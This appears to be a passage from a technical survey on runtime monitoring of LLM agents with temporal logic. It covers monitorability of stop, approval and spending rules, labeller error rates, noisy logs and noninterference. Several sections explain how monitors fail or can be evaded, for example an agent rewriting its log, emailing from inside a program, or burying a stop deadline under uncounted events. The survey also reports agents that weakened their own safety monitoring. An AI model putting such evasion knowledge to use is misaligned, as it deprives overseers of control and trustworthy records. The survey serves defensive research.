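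Every prefix can be extended to satisfy G F r or to violate it, so every state of both automata passes the emptiness check. Both machines then accept every prefix, and minimisation reduces their product to a single state that always outputs "inconclusive".

Translating a formula of length n into an automaton can produce exponentially many states, and determinisation can add a second exponential, so in the worst case the monitor has about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Some formulas need that many, so no construction of a single deterministic monitor can avoid this in general. Bauer and colleagues' implementation skips the full determinisation and tracks only the states that each automaton could currently be in. This avoids the second exponential in memory but requires more work per event.

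The formulas engineers write in practice are much easier. Mascle and colleagues rebuilt the monitors for the 97 formulas in the previous section, and none of the monitors had more than six states.

### Splitting "inconclusive"

Under three-valued LTL, the confirmation rule's monitor also has only one state, so its output is the same whether the agent has confirmed all its payments or none. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart consider this impractical because rules of this form are common. They propose a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, that combines the two readings. If three-valued LTL gives "true" or "false", that verdict stands. If it gives "inconclusive", the monitor evaluates the formula as though the run had just ended and outputs "presumably true" or "presumably false". An engineer can build such a monitor by running one for each reading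 side by side and combining their outputs.

For the confirmation rule, the monitor outputs "presumably false" while a payment awaits confirmation and "presumably true" otherwise, so an office can use the output as a warning. For F s (the agent eventually finishes), it outputs "presumably false" until the agent finishes and "true" afterwards. For G ¬b (no email ever goes to the press), it outputs "presumably true" until such an email is sent and "false" afterwards.

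The word "presumably" is misleading, however, because the monitor does not estimate what the agent is likely to do. An agent that confirms each payment within a minute still gets "presumably false" after each payment until it confirms. For G F r, the output shows only whether the latest event was a report.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out a worse case, in which the output is "presumably true" after every prefix of a run that violates the property. This can happen with the rule "from some point on the agent only reads files, or from some point on it only sends messages" if the agent alternates between the two forever. After every event, one half of the rule holds at the last step, so the LTLf verdict is true. But the agent never settles on either activity, so the endless run breaks the rule. They respond with truth values that depend on the type of formula, so a provisional verdict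 on an "eventually always" rule has a different label from one on other rules.

### How badly was the rule broken?

Robust LTL, the five-valued logic that made all 97 formulas monitorable, also refines the verdict. Mascle and colleagues express its grades through four conditions, ordered from most to least demanding. For "always p", the conditions are that p always holds (G p), that p eventually holds forever (F G p), that p holds infinitely often (G F p) and that p holds at least once (F p). The monitor reports each condition as true, false or not yet known.

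Their example is a drone that should fly stably for its whole mission but takes off in bad weather. A three-valued monitor reports a violation at take-off and keeps reporting it whatever the drone does later. The robust monitor outputs "no" for the first question and leaves the other three open. Once the drone steadies, the output for the last question becomes "yes", so the operator can see that the flight has been stable at least once.

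The richer verdicts add little overhead. In 76 of the 97 cases, the robust monitor had more distinct outputs than the three-valued one, and in the other 21 it had the same number. No robust monitor had more than eight states. On the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, the robust monitors were about 1.5 times as large as the three-valued ones on average. They took around 2.6 seconds to build, compared with 0.1 seconds, but an engineer builds a monitor only once.

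The gain on the 43 formulas that three-valued LTL leaves undetermined is smaller than "all monitorable" suggests. In Mascle and colleagues' detailed results, the robust monitor for each of these formulas has only two possible outputs. It never returns to an earlier output, so its output can change at most once in a run.

For the confirmation rule, the robust LTL monitor can settle only the least demanding question, whether there is at least one step at which the agent either makes no payment or makes one that it later confirms. Opening a file is such a step, so it is enough for a "yes". The office learns nothing about its unconfirmed payments, which the four-valued monitor would have shown. Some formulas are also still not monitorable in robust LTL, and negating a monitorable formula can make it unmonitorable. For example, G F r is monitorable, but ¬G F r is not.

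### When the end is visible

If a monitor can detect that a run has ended, it can decide every LTLf formula. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to translate any such formula into a finite automaton, which engineers can then determinise. The resulting machine reads the log once, and the formula holds exactly when the machine is in an accepting state after the last event. The confirmation rule therefore gets a definite verdict when the session closes, even though every prefix of an endless run is ugly for that rule.

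That verdict may come too late to be useful. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) addresses this with ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against LTLf rules. It uses four-valued verdicts during the session and two-valued ones at the end. Each rule may come with assumptions about the agent's environment. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if these assumptions hold, a finished run breaks a safety property exactly when some prefix of it already made the violation certain. For the ban on emailing the press, a check at the end therefore finds no violation that an ideal running monitor would have missed.

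Whether a run satisfies the confirmation rule depends entirely on the check at the end. Before that check, when the session is about to close, ContrAgent sends the agent a message listing what it still has to do, and records a failure only if the agent leaves something undone.

Even for safety properties, ContrAgent may not report a violation as early as is theoretically possible. After each event, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy, rather than building the full automaton. It reports a violation when this remainder simplifies to "false". Such a report is always correct, but the remainder may become impossible to satisfy some time before it simplifies to "false".

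Knowing that a run must end can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Under the pair of rules discussed above, which require a report after every payment and a payment after every report, the verdict after the first payment is "inconclusive" if endless runs are allowed. If every session must end, no continuation can satisfy both rules, so an ideal monitor would report the violation at that first payment.

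All this holds only if the log ends when the run does. If a crash or a time limit ends the session between a payment and its confirmation, the run violates the rule under LTLf, although the agent may have been about to comply. In 2003, Eisner and colleagues proposed two readings for truncated traces, which Bauer and colleagues compare with LTLf and the three-valued logic. The "weak" reading assumes that the agent would have met any pending requirement after the cut, and the "strong" reading assumes that it would not. On a log that stops before the agent finishes its task, F s is true in the weak reading and false in the strong one. An office that finds such a log could use the weak reading to look for rules that the agent had already broken, and set the pending ones aside.

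Someone must also decide what counts as one run. If an agent pays an invoice on Monday and confirms it on Tuesday, it keeps the confirmation rule when the whole week counts as one run, but breaks it when each day is a separate run, because midnight then in effect becomes the deadline for confirming.

An agent that is never reset has no such boundary. It may carry its tasks and memory forward indefinitely, so its log is always a prefix of a longer run. LTLf can still evaluate the log at any moment, but its verdicts are provisional, and once again no monitor can decide the confirmation rule.

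## Which requirements on an agent can one run settle?

Whether a monitor can settle a rule depends more on the rule's form than on its importance. For example, a monitor can detect every breach of a spending cap but no breach of "the agent eventually stops when told". We again assume a complete and correct log of a run with no fixed end, unless a rule contains a deadline.

### Prohibitions

The approval rule for one invoice was ¬pay(18) W approve(18). For all invoices, it is easier to write the rule as a condition on the past: G(pay(x) → O approve(x)), where O, read as "once", means "at this step or an earlier one". Kekatos and colleagues write their approval rules in this form. If an invoice has not been approved by the time the agent pays it, no later event can undo the violation. For the same reason, any rule that requires a condition on the past to hold at every step is a safety property.

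The formula allows the agent to pay one invoice twice on a single approval. G(pay(x) → X G ¬pay(x)) forbids a second payment and is also a safety property.

An approval rule is useful only if people have a chance to approve things. Users have no such chance in AgentDojo, because an approval has to respond to a proposed action, and each of the 6,899 recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contains only one user message, which sets the task before the agent starts. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 attacks. In τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks whose policy tells the agent to ask before it changes anything, users gave explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%).

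To monitor a spending cap, the office must include the amount in each payment event. The monitor keeps a running total, "spent", and checks G(spent ≤ 1,000). Xiao and colleagues handle "at most two transfers" similarly. They keep a counter outside the automaton, which reads only whether the count is within the limit. A limit on each payment is weaker because it doesn't restrict the total. In one of their examples, a $50 refund breaks a $42 limit, but two $40 refunds would not, although they total $80.

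G(spent ≤ 1,000) is permanently violated the first time the total passes 1,000, even if a supplier's refund later lowers "spent". An office might care only that the total eventually stays at or below 1,000. No finite log can settle that rule, which is written F G(spent ≤ 1,000). A cap on spending in any 24-hour period is a safety property, like the first rule, but plain temporal logic cannot add numbers. *SoK* makes this point about error rates over a rolling window, which need a richer language or a special encoding.

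To write rules about revoked access, the office needs one more event, revoke. The rule G(revoke → G ¬send) forbids every message after access is revoked, while G(revoke → (¬send W restore)) forbids messages only until someone restores access. The first message sent without access breaks either rule.

A monitor needs memory to check any of these rules. Xiao and colleagues built a short violating run for each of four rules: a refund needs an earlier policy check, a file must not change after an anti-money-laundering check, the agent may make at most two transfers, and the agent needs a new confirmation to send anything after reading untrusted content. Every call in these runs also occurs in some compliant run, so a filter that examines one call at a time misses all four violations. Their monitor caught all four. They designed the runs to show this difference, so the result doesn't measure how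 often agents break such rules.

### Finishing the task

A monitor can confirm the co-safety property F done when the agent finishes, but the agent may have broken prohibitions on the way. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores only the final state of a database. The older model Claude 3.7 reached the right state on all four attempts at 25–60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. But there was no task where all four attempts succeeded without breaking a procedural rule. Much of this gap came from a fairly minor rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the model succeeded on all four attempts without a violation at 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains.

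### Obeying every stop request

The rule "the agent eventually obeys every stop request" is G(stop_request → F stopped), which has the same form as the confirmation rule. If the office restarts its agent after each stop, no finite log can settle this rule either. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring this kind of rule futile. The same is true of G F r, which requires the agent to keep reporting forever.

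If the agent could never restart, the monitor could confirm compliance as soon as the agent stopped. It still couldn't detect an agent that never stops.

### What a deadline costs

The usual fix is to replace "eventually" with "within k steps". The new rule is G(stop_request → F≤k stopped), where F≤k means "at one of the next k events". A request followed by k events without a stop is a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor needs only a counter, which starts at a request, increases by one at each event and resets when the agent stops. If several requests are pending, it only has to count from the oldest, because one stop satisfies them all. *SoK* gives a similar rule, "a drift alarm fires within k steps", as an example of a condition on the past.

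Every run that meets the deadline rule also meets the original one, but an agent that stops at step k + 1 breaks only the deadline rule. An alarm therefore shows that the agent is late, but the agent may still stop. No choice of k makes the two rules equivalent, because an agent that takes one step to stop after the first request, two after the second, and so on obeys every request but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

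The choice of k is a trade-off. Suppose the office makes 1,000 stop requests in a year and the agent ignores ten of them. After each of the other 990, it finishes what it is doing before stopping, with a one-in-four chance of stopping at each event. The chance that it is still running after k events is then 0.75 to the power k. Suppose also that one event in five is a payment.

| Deadline k | False alarms on the 990 obeyed requests | Share of alarms that are real | Payments before each real alarm |
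|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 235 | 4% | 1 |
| 10 | 56 | 15% | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 76% | 4 |
| 40 | About 0.01 | 99.9% | 8 |

If the deadline is short, staff spend most of their time on an agent that was about to stop anyway. A longer deadline reduces these false alarms, but an agent that ignores the request can pay more invoices before the monitor reports it. If a false alarm costs €20 of staff time, the cheapest deadline is 6 events when each payment after an ignored request costs €500, and 14 events when each costs €50.

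A deadline counted in events also depends on which events reach the monitor. Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that dropping events that seem irrelevant changes what the deadline means. If the office's monitor ignores file reads, the agent can read a thousand files after a stop request without using up any of its k steps. An agent that hangs during a call produces no events, so the counter never reaches k.

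### Deadlines on a clock

Clock time solves the problem of the hanging agent. Each event gets a timestamp and each operator can have a time interval, so G(stop_request → F[0,30] stopped) gives the agent 30 seconds to stop after a stop request. Researchers had built monitors for timed rules for many years before *A Theory of (Linear-Time) Timed Monitors* (Amara, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account of which rules in an expressive timed logic a monitor can settle.

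If a monitor tracks time, its verdict can change even when no new event occurs. Grosen and colleagues consider the rule that event a must occur within the first 10 time units and event b must not occur within the first 20. If a occurs at time 3 and c at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is "inconclusive". If nothing else happens, it is "satisfied" by time 22. A monitor that updates only when an event occurs would miss this change, so Grosen and colleagues also compute the minimum time before each verdict is possible. Suppose b must occur between times 20 and 40, and the only event so far occurred at time 5.1. The monitor then cannot reach "satisfied" for at least 14.9 time units, or "violated" for at least 34.9.

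Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, derive a test that engineers can apply to the text of a rule. If the rule does not negate its temporal operators and each "eventually" has a deadline, a monitor can detect every violation, even if "always" is open-ended. If every operator has a deadline, as in "the agent finishes within eight hours", the monitor can always reach a verdict, whether the run complies or not. The proofs assume that time advances without bound, because otherwise infinitely many events could occur before a deadline and it would never arrive.

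A monitor can miss violations of a rule if one part of the rule has no deadline, even when other parts do. Suppose the agent must say "stopping" within five seconds of each request and then eventually stop. A monitor can detect a missing reply, but it can't detect a violation by an agent that replies promptly and keeps working, because the agent might still stop later. Amara and colleagues count a rule of this form as not monitorable because some violations never produce a verdict. Grosen and colleagues use the "every prefix" definition with time added, which makes the rule monitorable because the agent could always fail to answer a future request. An office that wants its agent to stop needs the stricter definition, which is the one Amara and colleagues use.

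A program can determine whether a timed rule is monitorable in Grosen and colleagues' sense if the rule is given as a deterministic timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks that never has a choice of moves. Grosen and colleagues proved that no program can do this for all nondeterministic timed automata.

These rules have had little testing on real agents. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge (a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe) contain no real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timed logs. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, their monitor passed a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export made 48 hours after consent.

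### Stopping when asked and being stoppable

The requirement "the agent stops when asked" describes what happens in a run. "The operator can always stop the agent" is stronger, because it holds only if a stop request would have worked at every moment of every run, whether or not anyone made one. This is a branching-time property, which means it concerns the tree of possible continuations from each moment, including those the run did not take.

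Two copies of the office agent, one with a working stop button and one whose button is disconnected, can produce identical logs if nobody presses either button all day. A monitor must then give both the same verdict, although the operator could have stopped only one of them. Both copies also comply with "stops when asked", because nobody asked either of them to stop.

A run with a stop request is more informative. If the agent obeys, the operator could stop it at that moment, but might not have been able to an hour earlier, in the middle of a bank transfer. If the agent is still running after 30 seconds, the claim that every request stops it within 30 seconds is false. An office can therefore run drills, making stop requests it doesn't need, but each drill tests only one moment. On a weaker reading, "can stop" means only that some possible continuation of the run leads to a stop. An ignored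 request doesn't disprove this weaker claim, because the agent might have stopped if its random choices had gone differently.

Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, in *If At First You Don’t Succeed*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a server that can receive a query, answer it, allocate memory or close the connection. A single run can disprove the rule "every interaction starts with a query" by starting with anything else. A harder rule is that a server able to receive a query must not also be able to close the connection. A single run can't disprove this rule, because the server breaks it only by having both options at the same moment, and a run that takes one option doesn't show whether the other was available. A single run can't prove the rule either, since a server that doesn't close the connection may still have been able to.

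Suppose a rule says that a server must not have both a query and a close available as its first action. Two runs of the same server can disprove this if one starts with a query and the other with a close, because both runs start in the same state. If the rule is instead about what the server can do after a query, two runs may not be enough, because the same query can leave the server in different states.

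A run can also satisfy a rule that its system violates. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes a process that can do *a* and then *b*, do *a* twice, or do *a* and then get stuck. A run that alternates *a* and *b* forever satisfies the rule "no second *a* straight after the first", but the process violates it because it can do *a* twice. Another rule in the paper requires that some event be possible after *a*. Every infinite run satisfies this rule because another event always follows, but the process violates it because it can get stuck. Likewise, a log in which the office agent keeps working cannot show whether the agent could have frozen.

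### Harm that the record does not contain

Suppose that a manager approves invoice 17, and the agent pays it, confirms the payment and finishes. Two months later, the firm discovers that the invoice was forged. The log breaks none of the rules above. "The agent causes no harm" would be a safety property, G ¬harm, if the log recorded harm as an event, but here the firm discovered the harm only after the log ended.

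The firm could keep the record open longer and add complaints and fraud reports to it. With a time limit, such as "no fraud report within 90 days of a payment", each payment gets a definite answer. But, as with the stop rule, the limit changes the requirement, because a fraud first reported on day 91 does not violate it.

Other consequences occur where the monitor cannot observe them. Ferrando points out that a task the agent delegates to another agent may continue outside the local system, so a message could go out after the office has revoked its own agent's access. Ferrando also distinguishes an attempted action from its completed effect. If pay(x) means a request to pay, an unapproved request permanently violates the approval rule, even if the request is refused and no money moves. If pay(x) means a completed payment, the refused request does not violate the rule. Requirements about what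 an agent "causes" add a further difficulty, because checking them involves comparing what happened with what would have happened in another run, where the agent acted differently.

Engineers replace "no harm" with a rule about events they can record. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flags every transfer fired on 79.2% of successful attacks against GPT-4o and on 44.0% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues narrowed the rule to transfers to payees who do not appear in earlier account records, which reduced the figures to 70.0% and 24.0%. There were only 25 of those harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the original. The narrower rule is a safety property that a monitor can check exactly, but it would not have caught the forged invoice if the forger was a known supplier.

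How well such rules work depends on how closely they fit the expected harms. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of the unsafe cases and 16.3% of the safe ones among R-Judge's 571 records. Xiao and colleagues wrote their rules from the benchmark's list of risks. Those rules flagged 87.0% of the unsafe cases, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. The cases they missed depended on the meaning of a text rather than the sequence of calls. Both results concern behaviour that a reader can recognise as unsafe from the record, so they don't measure how many harms appear only later.

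### Ten requirements compared

| Requirement | Class | What a monitor of one run can report |
|---|---|---|
| No payment without approval | Safety | Every violation, at the payment |
| Total spending stays under a cap | Safety | Every violation, when the total passes the cap |
| No messages after access is revoked | Safety | Every violation, at the first message |
| The agent eventually finishes its task | Co-safety | Completion, but never failure |
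| The agent finishes within eight hours | Safety and co-safety | Completion or failure, by the deadline |
| The agent eventually obeys every stop request | Neither; no good or bad prefixes | No final verdict, only which requests are pending |
| The agent keeps reporting forever | Neither; no good or bad prefixes | No final verdict, only the reports so far |
| The agent obeys every stop request within k steps | Safety | Every missed deadline |
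| The operator can always stop the agent | Branching-time | Only how the agent responded to requests in this run |
| The agent causes no harm | Safety if the log records every harm | Only harms that reach the log |

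## What happens when the monitor misreads or misses events?

The rule "send no personal data outside the firm" is a safety property, so a monitor can in principle report every violation at the message that causes it. But the messages that contain personal data must first be identified, and a mail log shows only the recipient and the text. A separate component, the labeller, has to classify the text. It turns raw text and tool calls into the events and propositions in the monitor's formula.

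Labelling a tool call is usually easy because the call has a name and arguments. Labels such as "contains personal data" and "warned the user" are harder because they depend on what a text means. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) note in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that one message may contain only part of the information the labeller needs, so it often has to read the conversation so far. For example, an agent might describe the risk of a payment in one message and name the payment in the next, so the labeller needs both messages to recognise the warning. Some facts, such as what the agent believes, may not be in the log.

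A temporal monitor's verdicts are guaranteed to be correct only if its labels are. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run can comply. The proof assumes a labeller that never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Labellers of free text don't meet that condition in practice.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the labeller wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000 as containing personal data, and that its errors are independent. The chance that n harmless messages all get the right label is 0.999 to the power n. For 1,000 messages this is 37%, so the monitor raises a false alarm in 63% of harmless runs of that length.

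| Harmless messages wrongly marked | False alarm in a run of 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The errors add up because the rule has the form "always", so one harmless message wrongly marked at any step makes the formula false, and the verdict is final. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 1,000 messages, the labeller could wrongly mark only about one harmless message in 19,500. Real violations are also rare. If the agent leaks personal data in 10 of 1,000 runs of this length, a monitor whose labeller wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000 also raises an alarm in about 626 of the other 990 runs. Even if it catches all ten leaks, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

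Misses don't accumulate in the same way. If the labeller overlooks 5% of the messages that contain personal data, it has a 5% chance of missing a run's only leak, however long the run is. For "eventually" rules, wrong labels cause false confirmations instead, because a single wrong "done" at any step makes the monitor report that the agent has finished. Under the approval rule for invoice 18, a wrong pay(18) can cause a false alarm, and a wrong approve(18) can hide an unapproved payment.

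In practice, errors are often correlated. A labeller that mistakes invoice numbers for phone numbers will cause a false alarm in almost every run that involves an invoice and perhaps none elsewhere. Its average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works for a particular rule.

Alamdari and colleagues restart the formula after each final verdict so that one wrong label doesn't determine the verdict for the rest of the run. But restarting can also cause errors. If a manager approves invoice 18, the approval rule is satisfied and the monitor restarts it. When the agent then pays the invoice, the restarted formula has no record of the approval, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation. To avoid this, the labeller has to supply the fact "invoice 18 has approval" at every later step, rather than a single approval event.

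### Labelling events or judging the whole log

An engineer could also skip the labels and have a language model list the violations directly from the whole log and the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared such "judges" with their system, TRAC, in which a language model only labels the steps and an ordinary program checks the LTL formulas by rewriting them after every step, as ContrAgent does.

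Their test logs came from language-model agents in three simulated settings. The agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, cooked a meal under four rules, or measured a temperature under five. One rule was to deliver package 2 before package 1, and another was to look around immediately after entering a room. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs using F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses.

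TRAC scored highest in all three settings, and it beat the largest models used as judges even when its labeller was a small model. Some judges also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and some received the correct labels for every step. The correct labels did not reliably improve the judges' scores, which suggests that the judges had trouble with the order and timing of events, not only with recognising them.

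The correct answers came from TRAC's own monitor running on exact labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while the judges could also lose points by counting repeated violations differently. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap may differ for current models.

The labellers' accuracy varied more between settings than between models. All six models were 98–99% accurate on the temperature task. For cooking, five were equally accurate, and the smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, was 87% accurate. For the trucks, all six were 77–79% accurate.

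If 78% accuracy meant an independent 22% chance of falsely breaking an "always" rule at each step, the monitor would wrongly report a violation within ten steps in 92% of compliant runs. TRAC still beat the judges on the trucks, so the errors were probably mostly in propositions or steps that did not affect the verdicts. Large and small models scored similarly, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps that some facts, such as whether part of a truck is free, are hard to infer from a single action.

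### Distant events and many rules

Alamdari and colleagues tested temporal reasoning separately by generating artificial logs in which every step was a plain sentence about an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. The facts were easy to read, and because they were unrelated, a model could not guess later events from earlier ones. Each model had to say whether a complete log satisfied a rule. Half the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

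The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which means that A occurs at some step and B at some later one. The distance between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at a distance of about 10 and eventually did little better than chance, while frontier models remained accurate. The second rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible sequences of events. Here frontier models also became less accurate with distance, and smaller ones fell to chance. The logs grew longer with distance, so the experiment does not separate the effect of distance from that of length.

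As the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, smaller models lost accuracy even on simple rules, and frontier models lost accuracy on complex ones. Adding irrelevant facts to each step had a similar effect. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

The models had to answer without tools. A model that could write and run a short program might do much better, and the researchers suggest studying monitors that language models write as code. Such a program would still need correct labels for events described in free text.

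### Predicting a violation

Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of TRAC that acts before a violation occurs. At each step, it samples possible continuations from the agent's model, labels them and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt, or take the next action from a copy of the model that is instructed only to follow the rules, not to do the task.

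The researchers ran each method 40 times in each setting and counted violations using exact labels. The interventions lowered violation rates overall without a significant loss in task performance. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of the three interventions helped, but an operator would have to find out which one. The sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment, so they may not reveal a violation that the agent would commit only after, say, an unexpected reply. A threshold that misses fewer violations causes more unnecessary interventions.

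### Rules that lack the facts they need

A labeller cannot recover an event that never happened or that nobody recorded. Kekatos and colleagues ran into this problem when they replayed the AgentDojo and STAC recordings. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, disabled a protection, made a payment, sent data out or operated a device. The rules flagged the final harmful action in 347 of 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). The researchers checked this result with four monitors, one with a formally verified core, and all four flagged the same attacks.

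The temporal reasoning was almost certainly correct but contributed very little. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, and the researchers found explicit ones in only 6 of the STAC attacks and 2 of the R-Judge records. Timestamps and changes in system state were missing too. With so little history to check, a list of keywords such as "delete" and "transfer" would have given the same verdicts.

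The AgentDojo figures given earlier for GPT-4o therefore measure how well an action's type separates attacks from ordinary work. Across 22 models, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

The study's labeller was itself a list of keywords, which it matched against the names of tools. On 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand, 90% of the types it assigned were correct, and it found 84% of those it should have assigned. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the analysis with four versions of the labelling:

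| Measure | Range across the four versions |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks flagged | 69.0–79.9% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | 26.0–43.9% |
| STAC attacks flagged | 61.7–73.1% |

An early version contained two small mistakes. It looked for the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated tools in the Slack tasks, and it counted some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes, without changing the formulas, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

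The number of approvals found also depended on the labeller. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages in STAC for approval language, instead of searching the tool names, they found it in 70 attacks with a loose search and in 39 with a strict one. Very little of it came before the harmful step, so better labelling could not have fixed the approval rules.

Researchers have proposed that future collections record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. The software that runs the agent has all this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. They also warn that text planted by an attacker can mislead a monitor that trusts anything that looks like account data.

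### What a damaged log can still prove

Logs can also lose events or put them in the wrong order. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) works out which conclusions remain valid. It considers four kinds of damage: an event disappears, a different event replaces it (as with a wrong label), two neighbouring events swap places, or an event appears twice.

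If at most l events in a log are mislabeled, k + l recorded occurrences of an event prove that it happened at least k times. For example, if up to three labels may be wrong, the log must show four emails to the press to prove that the agent sent at least one. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that any more sensitive alarm rule in LTL can raise false alarms. But even if the log shows no such emails, the agent may have sent up to three.

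This threshold can help with the labeller that wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000. Over 1,000 harmless messages, the chance of more than three errors is about 1.9%, so an office that waits for four marked messages would cut false alarms from 63% of clean runs to about 2%. But it would then usually fail to report a single leaked message, which is a serious drawback when the rule forbids even one.

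If a monitor misses events, its alarms remain correct, however many are missing, as long as adding events can never turn a violating run into a compliant one. Its confirmations of compliance remain correct as long as adding events can never make a compliant run violate the requirement.

| Rule | Can lost events make an alarm false? | Can they make a confirmation false? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never emails the press | No | The monitor never confirms this rule |
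| The agent eventually finishes its task | The monitor never raises an alarm | No |
| No messages after access is revoked | No | The monitor never confirms this rule |
| No messages after access is revoked, until someone restores it | Yes, if the restoration is missing | The monitor never confirms this rule |
| The agent stops within k steps of a request | Yes, if the stop is missing | The monitor never confirms this rule |
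| No payment of invoice 18 before its approval | Yes, if the approval is missing | Yes, if an earlier payment is missing |

Lost events can still make the monitor miss violations of any rule that can trigger an alarm. For example, if the only email to the press is missing from the log, the monitor raises no alarm.

These two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister stated in 2021 that they were also necessary, but Ferguson and colleagues give counterexamples. A monitor for "p always holds" never confirms the rule, so it cannot confirm it falsely, even though adding a single event without p would make a compliant run violate the rule.

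No useful formula is completely immune to replaced events. Suppose that replacing one event never changes a formula's verdict. Replacing events one at a time can turn any log into any other log of the same length, so all logs of that length must have the same verdict. Ferguson and colleagues prove that the verdict must then be the same for logs of every length. The formula G F r, which requires infinitely many reports, is immune, but only because its verdict is always "inconclusive".

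A second log can help if it is subject to a different kind of error. Suppose one log may have two neighbouring events swapped and another may have one event replaced. If both logs begin with approve(18), pay(18) and confirm(18), in that order, the approval actually came before the payment. The general theorem covers longer sequences of mutually exclusive events and guarantees that all but the last event occurred as logged.

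### Who controls the record?

All these guarantees assume limits on how the log can be damaged. Ferguson and colleagues prove that losing, replacing and repeating events can turn any non-empty log into any other, so a monitor's verdict is worthless if the agent can rewrite the log freely. Average error rates are little help, because an agent can hide a payment by changing only the events that reveal it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, so developers cannot assume that an agent will leave its monitor alone.

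One protection is to place the event recorder outside the agent's control. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) puts it between the agent's planner and the software that carries out the planned actions, so the record still shows the agent's calls even if an attacker has taken over the planner. The paper's monitor also has provisional verdicts, so a component that only estimates a text's meaning cannot produce a definite refusal on its own.

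A monitor can reach the wrong verdict even when the recorded events are correct, if their timing is wrong. A single tool call may open a channel, move a file and change the file's status at once. If the recorder writes these facts as three successive steps, the monitor miscounts any deadline measured in steps. The framework therefore gives all facts from one call the same timestamp.

A recorder in this position captures only what passes through it. If the agent can also send email from inside a program it runs, the log may show that it ran the program but not that it sent anything. Numbering the recorded events would help a reviewer detect a deleted entry, but not an email that was never recorded.

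## Which requirements need more than one run?

Even a perfect log of the morning's run can't show whether the agent's offer of 40 revealed anything about the firm's price limit, because that depends on what the agent would offer in a second run with a different limit.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs not affect what an outsider sees. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) uses a common version, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. In the office, the public inputs are the supplier's emails, and the public outputs are the agent's emails to the supplier.

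The following two runs together violate noninterference. In run A, the secret file gives a limit of 50, the supplier emails to ask for an offer, and the agent offers 40. In run B, the file gives a limit of 35, the supplier sends the same email, and the agent offers 30.

No trace property can express noninterference. Suppose there were a set P of traces such that a system satisfied noninterference exactly when all its runs belonged to P. Let A and B be two runs that together violate noninterference. An agent whose only possible run is A satisfies noninterference, because A agrees with itself, so A must belong to P. By the same argument, B belongs to P. An agent whose only possible runs are A and B would then have all its runs in P but violate noninterference, which contradicts the definition of P.

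*The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a real leak of this kind in EDAS, a website that manages submissions to academic conferences. An author's page listed one accepted paper, one rejected paper and two papers whose decisions were still pending. The "session" column said that a session was not yet assigned for the accepted paper and was blank for the rejected one. One pending paper had the same text and the other was blank, so the author could infer both decisions early. The leak appears only when someone compares rows, each of which came from a separate run of the program.

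### Hyperproperties and k-safety

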